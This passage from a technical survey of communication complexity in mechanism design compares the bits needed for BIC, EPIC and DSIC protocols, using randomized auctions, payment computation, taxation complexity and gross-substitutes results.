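The expert's preferences were infinitely precise, so it remained unclear whether BIC would still require many bits if values were simple numbers. Rubinstein and Zhao (2021) show in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* that it can. They study a seller with a single buyer, allow the protocol to toss coins, and count the average number of bits.

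Coin tosses can greatly reduce the communication required. In one example with two items, the revenue-maximising menu contains uncountably many lotteries. Without coin tosses, a buyer would need infinitely many bits to say which one he wants, but in Rubinstein and Zhao's randomised protocol he sends fewer than two bits on average.

For example, suppose there is one item and the buyer chooses a lottery that wins with probability p. The seller secretly draws a random number τ between 0 and 1, and the buyer wins if p is greater than τ. The buyer sends the binary digits of p one at a time, and the seller stops him at the first digit that differs from the corresponding digit of τ, since that digit settles which number is larger. Each digit differs with probability 1/2, so the buyer sends two digits on average. Until he is stopped, he learns only that τ matches the digits he has already sent, which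 gives him no reason to change the rest. To avoid transmitting an exact payment, the seller randomly charges either nothing or a fixed large sum, so that the expected charge equals that payment. This assumes that the buyer is risk neutral and can pay the large sum.

For a buyer who wants only one of n items, this method needs at most about n log n bits on average. Rubinstein and Zhao prove that when the values for different items are correlated, securing any constant share of the maximum revenue can require a number of bits proportional to n. The buyer's values in their example need just a few digits, and an honest buyer would need only about log n bits, because the seller could announce her random number and he could name the item that the mechanism would give him. A selfish buyer who knew the number would choose the lie that suited it best, so the seller has to keep it secret, just as the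 manager has to conceal the desired consequence.

The proof uses the fact that a selfish buyer's messages are more restricted than an honest buyer's. An honest buyer can send 0 for any set of types and 1 for the rest. A selfish buyer sends whichever bit leads to the better expected bundle and payment, so a flat boundary separates the types that send 0 from those that send 1. Under this restriction, there are too few short protocols to cover all the different revenue-maximising mechanisms.

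### Prices that are longer than the outcome

For many natural rules, EPIC requires few extra bits. To maximise welfare, participants can find the best outcome honestly and then report their own values for it, which is all the information the designer needs to set Groves payments. For ten people whose values have 20 binary digits, these reports add at most 200 bits. Fadel and Segal had no example in which EPIC required many more bits than honesty. In December 2020, two groups released examples on the same day in which it required exponentially more.

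In the example by Rubinstein and colleagues, the outcomes are numbered from 1 to n + 1. Bob has a string of n bits and does not care about the outcome. Alice's type includes a position i in the string, and she can accept only outcome i or i + 1. She has four possible types for each position. Two low types are almost indifferent between the two outcomes, with one slightly preferring i and the other i + 1. Two high types value outcome i + 1 about 2ⁱ more than outcome i, and differ slightly from each other.

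If Bob's digit at position i is 0, the rule gives the two low types different outcomes. Since both types are almost indifferent between these outcomes, the prices must be almost the same. If the digit is 1, the rule gives the two high types different outcomes, so outcome i + 1 must cost about 2ⁱ more than outcome i. If the first outcome is free, the price of the last outcome therefore encodes the entire string. For example, the four prices for the string 101 are about 0, 2, 2 and 10.

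With n = 1,000, an honest Alice sends her type in 12 bits, and Bob uses one more to choose between her two outcomes. An EPIC protocol needs at least 500 bits, because two runs of it would together reveal all 1,000 digits. One run uses a type of Alice who always gets the first outcome, the other uses a type who always gets the last, and the difference between their prices gives the digits. Under BIC, 13 bits are still enough.

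In *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (2020), Dobzinski and Ron give the other example, which has single-parameter types. Alice's payment depends on the area under a curve, as in Myerson's formula, and each of Bob's types gives a different area. They also show that, with two participants, the number of bits needed for EPIC depends, up to a constant factor, only on the number needed when participants are honest and the number needed to write down a price.

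With three participants, finding a price can require many bits even when the price itself is short. In another example from the same paper, the outcome depends on whether Bob's and Charlie's strings both have a 1 at one particular position, while Alice's price depends on whether they both have a 1 at any position. Finding her price requires a number of bits proportional to the length of the strings.

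In many cases, these large increases disappear if participants are risk neutral and the designer may randomise the payments. For single-parameter types, the designer can measure the height of the curve at one random point instead of computing the area, and the payment is still correct on average. Dobzinski and Ron prove that the number of bits required is then polynomial in the number of participants and the number of bits needed when participants are assumed to be honest. They extend this result to multi-parameter types that form a convex set. Even without randomisation, the increase is only polynomial when each participant either wins or loses.

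### Defending against strange replies

With private values, a direct mechanism turns every EPIC rule into a DSIC one, but participants then have to report their types in full. Rubinstein and colleagues show that there may be no way to make the conversion with fewer bits.

Their example has two groups of m items, with m set to 20 here. In each group, Alice values one set of ten items at 4, the remaining ten at 1, and any other set of ten at 0. A group can be split into halves in 92,378 ways, and for each split Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. Welfare is highest when the designer splits each group into the two sets Alice values and lets Bob take the half he values at 5.

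With only one group, a short DSIC protocol exists. Alice names her split in 17 bits without saying which half she prefers, and Bob picks a half. Naming any other split would earn her nothing, whatever Bob does. With two groups, Alice can name both splits and Bob can pick a half from each, in 36 bits total. This protocol is EPIC because, if Bob follows his own preferences, his choice from the first group doesn't depend on what Alice says about the second.

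But suppose Bob follows a stranger plan. If Alice names her true splits for both groups, he leaves her the half of each that she values less, for a total of 2. If she names her true split for the first group and a false one for the second, he leaves her the half worth 4 in the first group. Lying is then better for Alice, so honesty is not a dominant strategy. Bob gains nothing from this plan, but DSIC requires honesty to be at least as good for Alice as lying even when he follows it.

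To rule out such plans, the designer can make Bob commit before he hears from Alice. Bob must then state his preferred half for every split of both groups, which takes 184,756 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that every DSIC protocol for this problem needs a number of bits that grows almost as fast as 2ᵐ. While Bob's choices for Alice's true splits are still open in both groups, she cannot safely say anything that distinguishes her from a type who shares one of those splits. If Bob sends few bits, nearly all his choices remain open, so Alice can never safely reveal what the designer needs to know. They prove this bound first without payments and then, with a slightly modified example, for any payments.

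Secrecy therefore matters under both DSIC and BIC, but for different reasons. The designer hides information from a participant under BIC to keep that participant honest, and under DSIC to prevent strange replies that could make honesty unprofitable for someone else.

### Counting menus

In any EPIC mechanism, the others' types determine a menu of prices for each participant, who receives one of the best options on it. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2016) defines a mechanism's *taxation complexity* as the number of bits needed to identify which of its possible menus a participant faces. If a bidder might face any of 1,024 menus, the taxation complexity is 10, however long each menu is.

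If bidders may have any values for bundles, or any subadditive values, taxation complexity is never higher than communication cost. For two bidders and m items, Dobzinski also gives an upper bound:

(tax + tie)/2 ≤ cost ≤ 2(tax + m) + tie.

Here tax is the taxation complexity, and tie is the number of bits needed to choose the allocation when both bidders already know the menus. The upper bound comes from a simple protocol in which the bidders tell each other which menu they offer, name their best bundles, and settle any ties. A researcher can therefore prove that a truthful auction requires many bits by counting its menus, without analysing every possible protocol.

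Strange replies are less of a problem with two bidders. If the set of possible values is rich enough, Dobzinski's approach can convert any two-bidder EPIC mechanism into a DSIC one with only a polynomial increase in the number of bits exchanged. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) proves that the increase can be exponential with three bidders.

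Menus also help to separate EPIC mechanisms from honest protocols. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) considers three bidders who may have subadditive values or be *single-minded*, meaning that they want one particular bundle. Suppose two bidders are subadditive and could get a total value of c from the items, while the third is single-minded and faces a price of p for her bundle. If she values it at just over p, she buys it, and the remaining items may be worth almost nothing to the others. Welfare is then about p when c was possible. If she values it at just under p, she buys nothing, although the best allocation might have given her the bundle and still left c for the others. In the hard cases, finding a division that gives the two subadditive bidders more than c/2 takes exponentially many bits, so welfare is about c/2 when c + p was possible.

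The guaranteed share of the maximum is therefore at most the smaller of p/c and (c/2)/(c + p). The best price is p = 0.366c, where the two are equal and the bound is 36.6%. Ron and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that no deterministic EPIC mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee more than this, whereas 50% is achievable when bidders are honest.

### Auctions of many items

The clearest contrast between EPIC and DSIC in a standard auction concerns *gross substitutes*. A bidder's values have this property if raising the prices of some items never makes her stop wanting another item whose price has not changed. For example, a collector who has a value for each painting but wants at most two has gross-substitutes values. A buyer of shoes doesn't, because a higher price for the left shoe makes her stop wanting the right one. All gross-substitutes values are submodular, all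 submodular values are fractionally subadditive (also called XOS), and all fractionally subadditive values are subadditive.

With gross substitutes, honest bidders can find the welfare-maximising allocation of m items in polynomially many bits, and VCG payments make the procedure EPIC with little extra communication. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that every DSIC mechanism that always maximises welfare needs exponentially many bits, even with two bidders. Dobzinski's conversion does not apply here because the set of gross-substitutes valuations is not rich enough. Each of Alice's possible valuations gives Bob a different VCG menu, and there are so many valuations that identifying the menu takes exponentially many bits. An EPIC protocol can find Bob's best bundle without revealing the whole menu.

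A simpler case shows why a DSIC mechanism cannot use this shortcut. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a million identical units, and each additional unit is worth less to them than the one before. A binary search finds the best division in about 20 steps. If Alice gets s units, Bob's VCG payment is her value for all the units minus her value for s. Unless Alice has committed to those values, she can make Bob's price depend on what he said earlier, and he may then regret having been honest. She therefore has to reveal nearly her whole list of values in her first message. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that exact DSIC mechanisms for m units require at least a constant times m log m bits, while EPIC requires a number of bits polynomial in log m. But if the designer accepts welfare slightly below the maximum, a DSIC mechanism needs few bits here too.

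In October 2026, *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) resolved an open question by showing that deterministic DSIC mechanisms for gross substitutes need many bits even to come close to the maximum welfare. The result covers mechanisms that never pay bidders and never leave an honest bidder worse off. If such a mechanism uses at most 2^γ bits, where γ is between log m and m, the maximum welfare can exceed what it achieves by a factor of at least a constant times (m/γ)^(1/7). For XOS values the exponent is 1/5, and for general values the factor is proportional to m/γ, which an existing mechanism attains.

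The table gives these factors for polynomial communication, where γ is proportional to log m. It leaves out constant factors, except in entries of 1 and 1.58. A factor of 1 means the mechanism always maximises welfare.

| Values | Best honest protocol | Best known deterministic EPIC mechanism | Lower limit for deterministic DSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | (m/log m)^(1/7) |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) | (m/log m)^(1/5) |
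| General | √m | m/log m | m/log m |

Only the first row proves that DSIC mechanisms do worse than EPIC ones. In the other two rows, the best known EPIC mechanisms do no better than the DSIC limits, and nobody knows whether better ones exist. (The terminology can mislead here. *Truthful* usually means EPIC in this literature, as *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (2025) points out.)

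Qiu extends an argument by Dobzinski and colleagues. If a bidder's first message lets the other bidders determine her result, they can reward one message and punish another, as Bob did. A good DSIC mechanism must therefore settle most of what matters in the first messages, so it yields a good protocol in which all bidders speak once, simultaneously. But no such protocol exists in the hard cases. There, the bidders form groups, and each bidder has an exponentially long list of sets that might be valuable. In each group, one bidder places a high value on a set that doesn't conflict with the other groups' sets, but nobody in the group knows which set that is, and a single short message cannot describe the whole list.

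These limits describe what happens as m grows without bound. Qiu's construction for gross substitutes works only when m is at least ten billion times γ, or hundreds of billions of items, so the theorem gives no useful limit for an auction of 30 items. The theorem also applies only to deterministic mechanisms with many bidders. A lottery over DSIC mechanisms can come within a factor of about (log log m)² of the maximum welfare for XOS values, and therefore for gross substitutes too. But even a lottery over DSIC mechanisms needs exponentially many bits to guarantee 99.99% of the maximum with two gross-substitutes bidders.

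### Costs that bits do not measure

When a much shorter BIC mechanism can replace a DSIC one, it depends more on what is known or assumed about the participants. The three-bit auction charges Alice half her report because Bob's value is uniform, and no bit count includes the effort of learning that prior. Alice also has to trust that Bob will be honest. In the five-bit version, she can ignore the prior, and if they send their bits at the same time, she can ignore Bob's behaviour too.

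Participants can also do unlimited computation between messages without adding to the counts. A bidder can name her favourite bundle in 30 bits when there are 30 items, but she may have to compare a billion bundles to find it. Fadel and Segal mention the effort of explaining a mechanism as another omission, though people who use the same mechanism repeatedly need the explanation only once.

Some mechanisms also require secrecy, which may be difficult to provide. The expert must not learn too early what the manager wants, and the buyer of a lottery must not see the seller's random number. Dobzinski and colleagues assume instead that everyone sees every message. They note that at least one known mechanism could be made DSIC if participants had private channels to the designer and trusted the designer not to leak their messages.
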